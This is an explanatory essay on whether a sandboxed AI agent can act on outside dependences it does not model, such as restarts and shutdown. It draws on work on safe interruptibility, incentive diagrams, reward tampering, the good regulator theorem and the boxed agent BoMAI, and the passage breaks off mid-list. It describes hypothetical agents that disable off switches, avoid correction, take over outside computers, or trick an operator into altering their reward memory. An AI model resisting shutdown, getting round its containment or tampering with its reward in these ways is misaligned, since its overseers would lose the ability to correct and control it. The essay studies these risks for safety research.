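# Can an AI act on outside events it knows nothing about?

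## What does it mean to depend on a world one does not know about?

An AI agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions, and whose success someone measures, usually with a score. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that also scores their results. A sandbox might contain a chessboard, a software project or a simulated factory, but it runs on a physical machine that needs electricity, that someone pays for and that someone can turn off. An outside dependence is a causal link through which events beyond the sandbox change what happens inside it or change the score. Every sandboxed agent has outside dependences, and many of them may never show up in anything the agent observes.

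One can depend on something without knowing it exists. Sailors' health depended on vitamin C for centuries before anyone had the concept. But ignorance seems to limit what one can deliberately do about a dependence, and one line of thought in AI safety tries to use that limit. An agent that does not know an off switch exists will not, it seems, plan to keep people away from it.

### A simulated warehouse

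Suppose an agent packs parcels in a simulated warehouse. It sees shelves, boxes and a conveyor belt, and it can move things, pack them and write messages to a log. The agent earns 100 points for a full run. In 20% of runs, a person outside the simulation restarts the computer partway through, and the agent earns only 50. If the agent writes a long log message, it loses 2 points, but restarts fall to 5% of runs.

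The reason for the fall lies entirely outside the sandbox. Perhaps a technician restarts machines that look frozen, and writing to disk keeps a machine from looking frozen. The simulation contains no technician, and nothing on its shelves or conveyor belt is part of the reason.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a similar set-up, in which a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time that it goes out, it rains, and a human has to shut the robot down and carry it back in, for a reward of 0. Nobody meant the shutdowns to be part of the job, but they lower the average reward for going out to 0.5, so the robot has more incentive to stay indoors. This robot does go out into the rain, whereas the parcel packer depends on what happens in a room it never observes.

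### Two sources of behaviour

Whether the long log holds any attraction for the agent turns on where its behaviour comes from. It may come from planning. A planner compares actions by the consequences that its world-model predicts for them, the world-model being whatever in the agent predicts what will follow from its actions. In a neural network no one has labelled a component "planner", so a definition has to work without labels. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, offer one with three requirements:

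- The network has internal representations of high-level features of its environment that its behaviour could influence. They call these outcomes.
- It has internal representations of predictions about which high-level actions would lead to which outcomes.
- It consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, which they call its goals.

A parcel packer could meet all three with outcomes such as "the fragile parcel is in the padded box" without having any representation of a restart. How far trained networks plan in this sense was, in their view, an important open question.

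Behaviour can also come from selection, a process that keeps behaviours that scored well, regardless of why they did. Evolution is one example. Another is gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to improve the score. The two sources of behaviour can be hard to tell apart from outside. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a cat in a September 2021 written dialogue with Ngo, a fellow AI safety researcher. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, its brain changes a little, and on the next hunt it uses the changed responses without having to search through options at that moment. The responses are all directed towards catching mice because earlier hunts shaped them.

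### Drawing the dependence

A causal graph, which shows events as boxes and influences as arrows, makes it easier to see what the agent might be missing. The graph for the warehouse has boxes for the long log, the restart and the score. One arrow runs directly from the log to the score, because the long log lowers the score by 2 points. Another runs from the log to the restart, by way of the technician, and a third runs from the restart to the score.

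An incentive, as the word will serve here, is a gain in score or goal achievement available from influencing some variable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to read incentives off a graph of this sort. They mark one box as the agent's decision and at least one as utility, the quantity to maximise. They then ask whether the decision can affect utility by way of some variable X. An "instrumental control incentive" on X exists when, for every optimal policy and some decision d,

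E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here o is what the agent observes and U is utility under the optimal policy. U(X(d)) is utility when X takes the value it would have had under decision d and everything else stays the same. In the warehouse, X is the restart. If the agent's best choice of log and its cost stay fixed, but restarts happen at the rate that goes with the other choice, the expected score changes, so the incentive exists.

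Everitt and colleagues also prove that a graph with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to utility. In the warehouse, the chain runs from log to restart to score. "Allows" means only that some set of numbers would produce the incentive, and the method doesn't measure how strong it is.

They assume at the outset that the arrows follow the real causal structure of the environment, which is the important condition for the question of ignorance. The incentive on restarts therefore depends on the warehouse and the building around it, not on anyone's beliefs. Yudkowsky takes a similar view in the dialogue with Ngo. He places the danger of a powerful search for outcomes "in the territory itself", because which actions would really bring about more of something does not depend on what anyone believes.

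A planner, however, chooses actions using its world-model, which can also be drawn as a graph. The agent's graph may lack the restart box, or include it without an arrow from the log. In both cases, the link from log to restart is an unmodelled dependence, meaning that it exists in the world but is missing from the agent's world-model. If we apply the shortcut to the agent's graph instead of the world's, there is no chain from log to restart to score.

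So an incentive can exist without changing behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define terms for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their example is a system that recommends content and is scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. If some users are harder to predict than others, the system could score better by driving them away. That incentive is *present*. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually drives those users away. It may not pursue even a revealed incentive, because the behaviour is too hard to learn or another incentive outweighs it.

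Krueger and colleagues define all of this by what the learner does or would do, not by what it represents. Their definitions therefore allow an awkward case, in which training reveals an incentive to a learner that does not represent why the behaviour is rewarded.

### Knowing and caring

The long log prevents restarts, but the agent may not have this link in its world-model, and even if it does, it may not care about restarts. Caring here means only that the effects of a restart make a difference to how the agent ranks its options, and doesn't imply any feeling.

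Work on interruption shows most clearly the difference between not knowing about an event and not caring about it. Orseau and Armstrong ask how to ensure that their robot does not learn about human interruptions, "or at least acts under the assumption" that there will be no more of them. They aim for the second, which is closer to indifference than to ignorance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's notice *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) describes the target as an agent that may have been interrupted before but still acts as though it never will be again.

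Some ordinary learning methods already come close to learning as if they were never interrupted. Q-learning keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each situation, and updates it on the assumption that the action it currently rates best will come next. If a human forces a different action, that action does not lower the estimate for the step before it. A related method, Sarsa, updates on whatever action really came next, so interruptions affect its estimates and it can learn to avoid the places where they happen. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, given enough exploration, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

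In a later comment on his dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky is dismissive of results about learners that cannot plan for situations they have never been in. He thinks it is obvious that such a system does not learn to avoid shutdowns if nobody updates it on them. This objection has some force against Q-learning, but less against the other half of the 2016 paper, where Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised agent that no real computer could run and that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic computable environment.

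An agent might also know a great deal about the outside world and be wrong only about its own place in it. *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (SilentCal, 2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes building an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, that is certain its actions affect neither the world it observes nor its own internal state. Its causal graph contains all the variables and lacks only the arrows leading out of its own actions. Suppose this oracle needs a calculation too long for its hardware, and by accident it takes over thousands of computers, which do the work and send back the result. It could not conclude that it had caused this. It might watch researchers working with an AI just like itself and deduce how that AI could break out of its hardware, while regarding the same steps as futile in its own case.

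SilentCal borrowed the flaw from an old puzzle about idealised agents, in which an agent that cannot conceive of its actions damaging itself will eventually drop an anvil on its own head. The flaw is serious in a robot, but an oracle has few ways to damage itself. SilentCal rated the proposal "likely wrong" but did not know what the error would be.

### The safety argument

Behind that proposal lies a more general argument, which needs four premises.

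1. The agent's behaviour comes from comparing the consequences that its world-model predicts for its actions.
2. A dependence missing from the world-model changes none of those predictions.
3. Developers can build a useful agent whose world-model lacks the dependence.
4. The dependence stays missing for as long as the agent runs.

The agent therefore has no reason to act on the dependence. In particular, it has no reason to resist when people outside stop it.

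Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an undated page from a wiki on AI alignment, considers an AI that does know about the world it depends on. It places the threshold for trouble at the point where the AI understands that it runs on a computer and that it will take no more actions once the computer is off. After that point, we should expect the AI, by default, to look for ways to prevent a shutdown.

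The argument matters for correctability, which is whether an AI lets people stop or change it. A planner that knows about shutdown will usually have a reason to avoid it, because being shut down would interfere with its goals, whatever they are. If keeping the planner ignorant of shutdown worked, it would remove that reason without anyone having to get the AI's goals right first.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is modest. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive for a behaviour is different from forbidding it, since the behaviour may still occur incidentally. The parcel packer might write long logs because they help it keep track of parcels, and so prevent restarts even though it has no reason to prevent them. Having no reason to resist also doesn't give an agent a reason to cooperate. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* traces to a 2014 proposal the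 hope for AIs that reliably want to help their programmers, but an agent that has never heard of programmers cannot want to help them.

Selection threatens the premise that behaviour comes from comparing predictions. SilentCal concedes that an AI of the "try random stuff, repeat whatever gets results" kind would make the oracle design impossible, and that even a well-built oracle might construct a helper program that works this way. If training keeps whatever scored well, and long logs scored well, an agent can develop a habit of producing long logs without predicting anything about restarts.

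An agent needs knowledge to be useful, which casts doubt on the premise that a useful agent can lack the dependence. The most capable systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which often mentions computers, technicians and off switches. Ngo and colleagues observe that language models trained on internet text can describe neural networks and their uses at length. They expect the most capable models to get better at identifying which of this knowledge applies to themselves and using it when they act, a skill they call situational awareness. They expect this partly because a model that knows its own abilities can better judge which course of action will succeed.

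Another reason it is hard to leave out one chosen fact is that most facts are linked to many others. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) considers how to build an AI that predicts everything else in the world superbly but does not know what is in your basement. He suspects that simple attempts would produce an AI containing something that was not technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose. He allows that a partial exclusion might be good enough in practice.

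The remaining threat is that an agent could acquire the missing dependence by inferring facts about the outside from clues in the sandbox, without being told. Arbital lists direct teaching by programmers as only one way an AI could come to understand its situation; another is being general enough to learn the facts unaided. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely this is. Ngo finds it plausible that one could build an agent that solves scientific problems with very little self-awareness, and he doubts that an AI would start modelling itself unless training pushed it that way. Yudkowsky compares this to building a driving system that can handle red cars but not blue ones. The skills overlap so much that training for one also produces the other, and a system good at finding the hidden causes of its data may be only a small step from recognising that it and the machine it runs on are among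 those causes.

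## Can a planner act on a dependence missing from its model?

The safety argument begins with an agent that compares the consequences its world-model predicts, and it works for an ideal planner. An ideal planner's model may be badly wrong, but the planner makes no mistakes in working out what the model implies and always takes the action with the highest expected score.

### Expected score inside the model

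To value an action, decision theorists multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives the action's expected utility. Many of them add that the probabilities are subjective. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), Sjölander complains that their formulas rarely show this, and gives the agent's own model a separate symbol, M. For a planner that reasons about causes, the rule is then to choose the action a with the highest value of

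EU_M(a) = Σ P_M(o | do a) × U(o)

The sum runs over every outcome o in the model. U(o) is the score in that outcome, and P_M(o | do a) is the probability the planner's model assigns to o if the planner does a. The formula doesn't use the real probabilities. If the model has no outcome in which someone restarts the computer, the sum has no term for a restart, and the planner makes the same choice whether restarts are common or impossible.

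Now suppose that the model does contain restarts, as a variable X. Grouping the outcomes by the value x that X takes gives

EU_M(a) = Σ P_M(x | do a) × V_M(a, x)

where V_M(a, x) is the expected score from action a when X has the value x. An action can work through X only by changing the first factor, the probability of x. If the model has no chain of arrows from the action to X, that factor is the same for every action, and we can write it P_M(x). The difference between two actions a and b becomes

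EU_M(a) − EU_M(b) = Σ P_M(x) × [V_M(a, x) − V_M(b, x)]

In the warehouse, a long log lowers the score by 2 points whether or not a restart happens. The bracket is therefore −2 for every x, and since the probabilities add up to 1, restarts cancel out of the comparison.

Cancellation isn't always this complete. An umbrella is more useful in the rain, so the chance of rain matters when deciding whether to carry one, even though carrying it doesn't change the weather. Similarly, a planner that knew about restarts but believed it couldn't influence them might pack the most valuable parcels first. It would be adapting to restarts but would have no reason to choose anything for its effect on them.

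### Three planners in the warehouse

Three planners with different models could face the same choice of log. An ignorant planner has no restarts in its model. A fatalist knows that restarts spoil 20% of runs but thinks they happen regardless of the log. An informed planner knows that a long log cuts that share to 5%.

| Planner | Predicted score, short log | Predicted score, long log | Choice | Real average |
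|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 100 | 98 | Short | 90 |
| Fatalist | 90 | 88 | Short | 90 |
| Informed | 90 | 95.5 | Long | 95.5 |

The 95.5 comes from 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 50 − 2. Only the informed planner writes long logs, although all three planners have the same goal and work in the same building.

The fatalist could defend its choice case by case. If a restart comes, a short log earns 50 points and a long one 48. If none comes, they earn 100 and 98. The short log earns 2 more points either way. This argument is closely related to the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made a foundation of decision theory in the 1950s. *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* gives his formal version, which is that the preference between two acts should depend only on the events in which their consequences differ. But reasoning by cases is safe only if the event is causally independent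 of the choice, a condition that *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* includes in its own version of the principle. The fatalist wrongly believes that restarts meet this condition.

The fatalist's mistake is also hard to discover. It expects 90 points and gets 90, so as long as it never writes a long log, its results will match its model. The ignorant planner expects 100 points but averages 90, so its results contradict its model.

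The informed planner, on the other hand, knows more than it needs to. A restart loses 50 points and a long log loses 2, so the log is worth writing if it prevents restarts in more than 4% of runs. The planner doesn't have to be sure of its model, either. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent that does not know the true causal model and spreads its belief over several possible ones. If our planner gives probability q to the true model and the rest to the fatalist's, the expected gain from a long log is 7.5q − 2 points, which is positive when q is above about 27%.

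According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage himself considered the theory valid only in a "small world", where it is always feasible to look before you leap. The ignorant planner treats the warehouse as a small world when it is part of a large one.

### The real diagram and the believed one

The warehouse graph, with its decision and its score marked, is a causal influence diagram. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states in its summary of the method that an arrow into the decision box represents information the agent has when it decides. Everitt and colleagues' test for a control incentive is whether a chain runs from the decision through X to utility, so arrows into the decision don't affect the result. Hiding restarts from the parcel packer's cameras would therefore not remove its incentive to prevent them. A planner can act to influence something it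 never observes, provided that its model connects its action to that thing.

The test also excludes things the agent would benefit from controlling but cannot affect. The packer would score more if the power supply never failed, so the power supply has what Everitt and colleagues call positive value of control. But nothing the packer does affects the power supply, so the packer has no control incentive on it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) made this distinction because an earlier definition had included events that an agent could not feasibly bring about.

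The diagram of the real situation shows what would raise the score, but to predict behaviour we need the diagram on which the agent's choices are optimal. Langlois and Everitt (2021) use diagrams in the second way in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, and note that the structure a learning algorithm optimises may differ from the true one.

A small grid world in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows how much a dependence missing from a planner's model can change its behavior. The designers want an agent to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The reward function is corrected if the agent walks past the user. One planner takes into account that a new reward function would change what it does later, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. Another plans as if it would pursue its current reward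 at every future step. It has no reason to avoid the user, walks past and ends up collecting diamonds.

The result also depends on other arrows being absent. For example, the reward function must not directly affect the rest of the world. If others could read it, the agent might have an incentive to change it to look more cooperative. Cutting only the most obvious path from correction to reward is therefore not enough, because a planner can use any path that remains.

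A missing arrow can also reduce the reward an agent earns. Langlois and Everitt trained several algorithms on two small tasks. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can get a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning learns as if nothing ever overrode its actions, so it left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. A method that searched directly for the policy that earned the most reward disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Q-learning doesn't plan, but its choices are the best ones for a world without overrides. Langlois and Everitt suggest that this can still be useful, because designers can "intentionally blind agents from certain properties of their environment" to make them easier to control.

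Developers can get a similar effect without keeping the agent ignorant, by changing what it optimises. Everitt and colleagues discuss a post-recommending system that might manipulate users' opinions to get more clicks. They suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward. In the warehouse example, developers would score each run as if no restart had happened. Even the informed planner would then compare 100 with 98 and write a short log.

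*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) leaves the variable in the score but stops counting the agent's influence on it. The agent evaluates each action as if the protected variable behaved as it would under some default action. With the short log as the default, the informed planner would assume a 20% restart rate for both choices and compare 90 with 88. This objective would make it act like the fatalist, even though its model includes the effect of its choice on the restart rate.

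Another way to cut paths is to train agents to optimise one step at a time, with approval in place of later reward. *MONA* (2025) describes such agents and uses Everitt and colleagues' test to compare them with ordinary reinforcement learning. By that test, an ordinary agent has a control incentive over every later state, while these agents have none beyond the current step.

These approaches look safer than ignorance in one respect, because they don't fail when the agent learns something. But someone must know which path to cut, whereas ignorance of the whole outside world, if anyone could arrange it, would cover even dependences nobody had thought of. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot determine the effects their method needs, so developers would have to rely on assumptions about how the world works.

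### Petrol and gin

Philosophers of action have long asked whether a fact can be someone's reason for acting if that person doesn't know it. In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams thinks it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although the man thinks he does. Yet if the man drinks it, his false belief explains his action just as a true one would have.

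The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates three kinds of reason. A normative reason counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is one for which someone acts. An explanatory reason explains what they did, whether or not they had it in mind. On most accounts, a consideration can be someone's motivating reason only if they at least believe it. Some philosophers require knowledge when the reason is a fact. In John Hyman's example, a man bets on a horse on a hunch. Even if the horse wins, the fact that it was going to win did not guide him.

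We can treat the parcel packer's beliefs as whatever is in its world-model. If that model leaves out the technician's habits, they cannot be the planner's motivating reason for anything. If the planner writes long logs to keep track of parcels, the technician's habits explain why its runs last longer, but not why it writes the logs.

Externalists reply that reasons are facts, which hold whether or not anyone notices them. The philosopher Judith Thomson imagined that, by a freak coincidence, flipping the light switch in your home will badly burn your neighbour. You couldn't know this, but that fact seems to count strongly against flipping the switch. Similarly, an adviser who knew about the technician would correctly tell the packer to write long logs.

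Williams can accept much of this. He thinks a person can have a reason without knowing it, if learning some fact would motivate them. The fact must be fairly close and immediate, since otherwise we say only that they would have a reason if they knew it. He disagrees with the externalists about motives, not information. Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, hates everything about military life, but his family insists that there is a reason for him to join the army. Williams argues that such a claim, even if true, could never by itself explain what Owen does. The explanation also needs a psychological link, which he thinks is probably belief.

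The safety argument requires only that the planner won't act on a dependence missing from its model. An externalist can hold that the ignorant planner has an excellent reason to prevent restarts and still agree that this reason won't motivate it. So the conclusion that an agent has "no reason" to act on an unmodelled dependence is best understood as a claim about motivating reasons.

But people can act on very little information about their reasons. Another example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concerns Nate, who loves surprise parties but hates them when the surprise fails. A party is waiting for him at home, but it can't be his reason for going there, because knowing about it would ruin it. A friend can still tell him that he has a very good reason to go home, without saying what it is. If Nate trusts the friend, he goes, even though his model of the situation doesn't include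 the party.

### How little the planner needs

The parcel packer's record of its past scores can play the role of Nate's friend. Suppose the packer has no concept of a restart but tries both long and short logs and keeps an average score for each. Over time, the averages approach 95.5 for long logs and 90 for short ones. Scores vary a lot from run to run, but after about 70 runs of each kind the expected gap is twice its standard error, a common rough test of whether a difference is more than chance. A planner that chooses the log length with the higher average writes long logs, and restarts fall to 5% of runs, as they do with the informed planner.

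The diagram this planner believes has a single arrow, from log to score. It has no box for restarts, so testing it for a control incentive on restarts finds none. For this planner, preventing restarts is a side effect of earning points. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude side effects from their definition of a control incentive, and Farquhar and colleagues would call their method safe only where unintended effects are unlikely to do harm. Here, the unintended effect is preventing restarts, which a developer might have wanted to rule out.

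A correlation can mislead. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, mention a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with sales that might have happened anyway. Suppose long logs in the warehouse had no effect, but the packer mostly wrote them at night, when the technician was at home. Long logs and full runs would still be correlated.

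Whether the planner makes this mistake depends on its decision rule. An evidential planner estimates the score to expect given that it writes a long log, so it would write one. A causal planner estimates what writing the log would cause. Sjölander explains the difference with an old puzzle in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smoking is then associated with cancer even if it doesn't cause it, and only the evidential rule counts that association against smoking.

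But even a causal planner doesn't need to understand the mechanism. It can choose the length of its log at random for a while, which breaks any link between the log and the time of day. Ambuehl and colleagues give the American draft lottery as a human example. Because chance decided who had to serve, economists could measure the effects of military service without first working out why people normally enlist. The packer would likewise learn from random trials that long logs raise its score, without learning anything about technicians.

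This puts pressure on the premise that a dependence missing from the world-model changes none of its predictions. The packer's model has no restarts in it, but restarts have shaped the two averages on which it relies. We could save the premise by saying that a dependence is missing only if it has left no trace in any of the model's estimates. Developers would then have to keep out the statistical effects of restarts as well as the concept. They would also have to do this wherever the agent can compare its actions with its scores, which is what most training consists of. (Whether training could produce the same habit in an agent that predicts nothing at all is a separate problem.)

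A richer model lets a planner invent more actions. With even a crude variable such as "runs sometimes end early", the packer could look for other ways to make early endings rarer, and could judge an untried action by its likely effect on them. It still wouldn't need to know that it runs on a computer. If its model also contained a person who decides when to restart, it could write log messages meant to change that person's mind. The planner with two averages can do neither. If the technician began to ignore the logs, the gain from longer logs would disappear and that planner would go back to short ones, without knowing that there was anything else to prevent.

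## Will a capable learner come to model the outside anyway?

A planner that keeps two average scores can prevent restarts without representing them, but only while the technician keeps responding to logs in the same way. A more capable agent would cope when the technician retires or the company changes its rules. Could it do that without modelling anything outside the sandbox? Some theorists have tried to prove that competence requires a model. Others have designed an agent that learns as much as it can and still has no reason to interfere with the outside.

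### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. People often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. If so, no agent could manage a sandbox well without a model of whatever disturbs it.

The theorem itself is much weaker. It counts a regulator as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the theorem establishes only that at least one of the best regulators always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed rule as a model, but the rule may prescribe the same response in every state. For example, if a door's position has to be as predictable as possible in all weathers,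 locking it permanently achieves this, and "always locked" would then count as a model of the weather. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism and doesn't accept a fixed rule as meaningful evidence that an agent has a model.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt prove a result closer to what people wanted from the older theorem. They ask what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. They describe the environment as a causal graph with probabilities, and a change as an intervention on the graph, such as fixing one variable at a chosen value. The agent knows what has changed but gets no practice in the new conditions.

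If the agent makes the best possible decision after every such change and every random mixture of changes, its decisions are enough to work out the graph, and the probabilities in it, for all the direct and indirect causes of its utility. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable affects how widely scores vary but never their average.

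The proof is a procedure for extracting the model, which we can try out in the warehouse. Suppose the parcel packer can start with the valuable parcels or the easy ones, and its choice doesn't affect whether a restart happens. If a restart happens, starting with the valuable parcels earns 60 points and starting with the easy ones earns 50. If no restart happens, the scores are 90 and 100. The packer should therefore start with the valuable parcels if a restart is more likely than not.

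An investigator knows these scores but not how often restarts happen. She tells the packer that the building will run as usual with probability q, and that otherwise someone will pull the plug halfway. When q is close to 0, the packer starts with the valuable parcels. When q is 1, it starts with the easy ones. Suppose it switches at q = 0.625. At that point, the overall probability of a restart must be exactly one half, so if p is the usual restart rate,

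0.625p + 0.375 = 0.5

and p is 20%. The investigator has worked out the restart rate by watching the order in which an agent packs parcels. The full procedure repeats this with other interventions. By fixing one hidden variable and checking whether the probabilities of the others change, it recovers the arrows as well.

Real agents make mistakes, but if an agent's expected utility is always within a small amount δ of the best possible, the procedure still recovers an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model contains enough information to make good decisions after changes of this sort.

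Two of Richens and Everitt's conditions matter for the warehouse. The best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise an agent could ignore every change and still do well. The decision must also not affect utility by changing the environment. The packing order meets this condition, but the length of the log does not, because it affects utility through restarts. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to decisions like the log, but they have not proved it.

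### Agents with many goals

The later theorem, by Richens and colleagues, does cover agents that act on their environment. It applies when the environment has a finite number of states, every state can be reached from every other, and the rules don't change over time. The agent must always see the current state in full. It receives goals made of up to n sub-goals, such as fetching a box, sealing it and returning to the shelf. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

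Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, then determines an estimate P̂ whose error is limited:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

An agent needs a more accurate model to handle longer plans. For example, if an event has a probability of 20% and the agent has a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 19 percentage points if the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, 6 points if it can handle 101, and 2 points if it can handle 1,001.

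This proof also relies on finding the point at which a choice switches. Suppose the conveyor belt jams 20% of the time when the agent runs it at full speed. An investigator asks the agent to run it at full speed 100 times and get either at most r jams or more than r, and sets up the goal so that the agent's actions reveal which one it is trying for. "More than r" is the better bet when r is small, but "at most r" becomes better once r reaches about 20. The investigator can therefore estimate the probability of a jam from the value of r at which the agent switches.

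Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but the models extracted from them still had a low average error.

Agents that care only about immediate results are an exception. If all of an agent's goals must be met right after its next action, no procedure can recover anything about the probabilities from its choices, even if those choices are perfect. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

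An agent may not be using a world-model even when an investigator can extract one from it. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show that the agent plans with the model, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. A large enough stock of habits, one for each situation and goal, would satisfy the theorem just as well. The safety argument is about what a planner's world-model predicts, so the theorems challenge it but do not refute it. They show that a capable agent must contain the information somewhere, where a planner could use it.

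### The parts of the outside that an agent must model

Neither theorem implies that a capable agent has to model the whole world. Richens and Everitt's result covers only the causes of the agent's utility. The technician's habits are included because they affect restarts, which affect the score, but the colour of the technician's coat is not. A variable the agent never observes can be included if a change in it would change the best decision. A clock on the wall that has no effect on restarts can also be included if the packer uses it to tell whether the technician is at work.

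Of these causes, the agent has to model the ones whose changes it must cope with. The theorem assumes that it can cope with changes to all of them. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent able to cope with fewer changes would reveal a less complete model, although they don't work out how much less. If restarts always spoil 20% of runs, in training and afterwards, the packer can start with the easy parcels every time and never represent a restart. But if the rate moves between 5% and 80% and the packer has to choose the right order each time, its choices must carry information about restarts. The theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to model outside variables whose changes it doesn't have to cope with, though it may still learn about them in other ways, such as from descriptions in its training data.

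The theorem about many goals leaves more gaps. The packer can't see a technician in another room, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. The theorem also doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because an agent cannot leave that state. For an event that happens once in 10,000 tries, the agent with 101 sub-goals could be wrong by up to 0.15 percentage points, about 15 times the event's real probability, so the theorem doesn't rule out that this agent treats the event as impossible.

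A developer who wanted to keep an agent ignorant of restarts could try to make restarts very rare or keep their rate constant. But offices and staff change, and an agent that performed badly whenever they changed would be less useful.

### A sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter instead let the agent learn whatever it can, and arrange its situation so that accurate beliefs give it no reason to seek power outside. They call the agent Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, and extend the approach in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

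They contrast it with AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learner that considers every computable hypothesis about its world. AIXI would probably come to believe that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If it then found a way to take control of that key, it would do so.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two layers of vacuum and two of concrete, with a metal cage to block radio signals. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

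The agent chooses its actions only to raise its reward in the current episode. It cannot affect the outside until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that reward, so it has no control incentive there. "Myopic" means only that the agent ignores later episodes. It can still plan many steps ahead within an episode, so it isn't one of the agents that need no model because their goals are immediate.

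BoMAI has to learn all this from experience. It starts with a huge set of possible world-models, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and plans with it. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and this happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from it. Because BoMAI's initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the mentor's share of episodes falls towards zero.

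Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions become accurate for the actions it takes, and that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They assume that the true world is among the agent's world-models and has a prior probability above zero. The agent would in effect have to simulate the entire world, along with many alternatives, which no real computer could do.

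### The penalty on memory

Accurate predictions don't guarantee safety, because two world-models can make the same predictions about everything the agent has done and different predictions about things it has never tried. For example, the reward might be the number the operator gives in one model and the number stored in the computer's memory in the other. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits both equally well. But an agent that believed the second might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with "nice" properties does not by itself ensure that the agent behaves nicely.

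They use the prior to favour the first model. Each world-model is a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes predicted observations and rewards on a third. It computes on two more tapes, a short one of length ℓ and an unlimited one. It can move along the unlimited tape only between episodes, when it cannot write predictions.

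A machine that keeps track of the outside during an episode therefore has to fit that information on the short tape. A machine that treats the outside as frozen until the door opens can put the work off and catch up between episodes, when it has unlimited room. The prior weight of each machine is proportional to

β^Space / (S² × N_S), where Space = ℓ + log₂ S

Here S is the machine's number of internal states, N_S is the number of machines with that many states, and β is between 0 and 1. Each extra cell on the short tape multiplies the weight by β. If β is one half, ten extra cells make a world-model about a thousand times less likely at the outset.

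Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if the reward it describes doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode have influenced. Their main premise, the Space Requirements Assumption, is that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign takes up more space than the true model does. The idea is that it has to keep track of the outside as well as the room. The safety theorem then needs three steps:

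1. From some episode onwards, the model the agent picks is accurate about the actions the agent takes.
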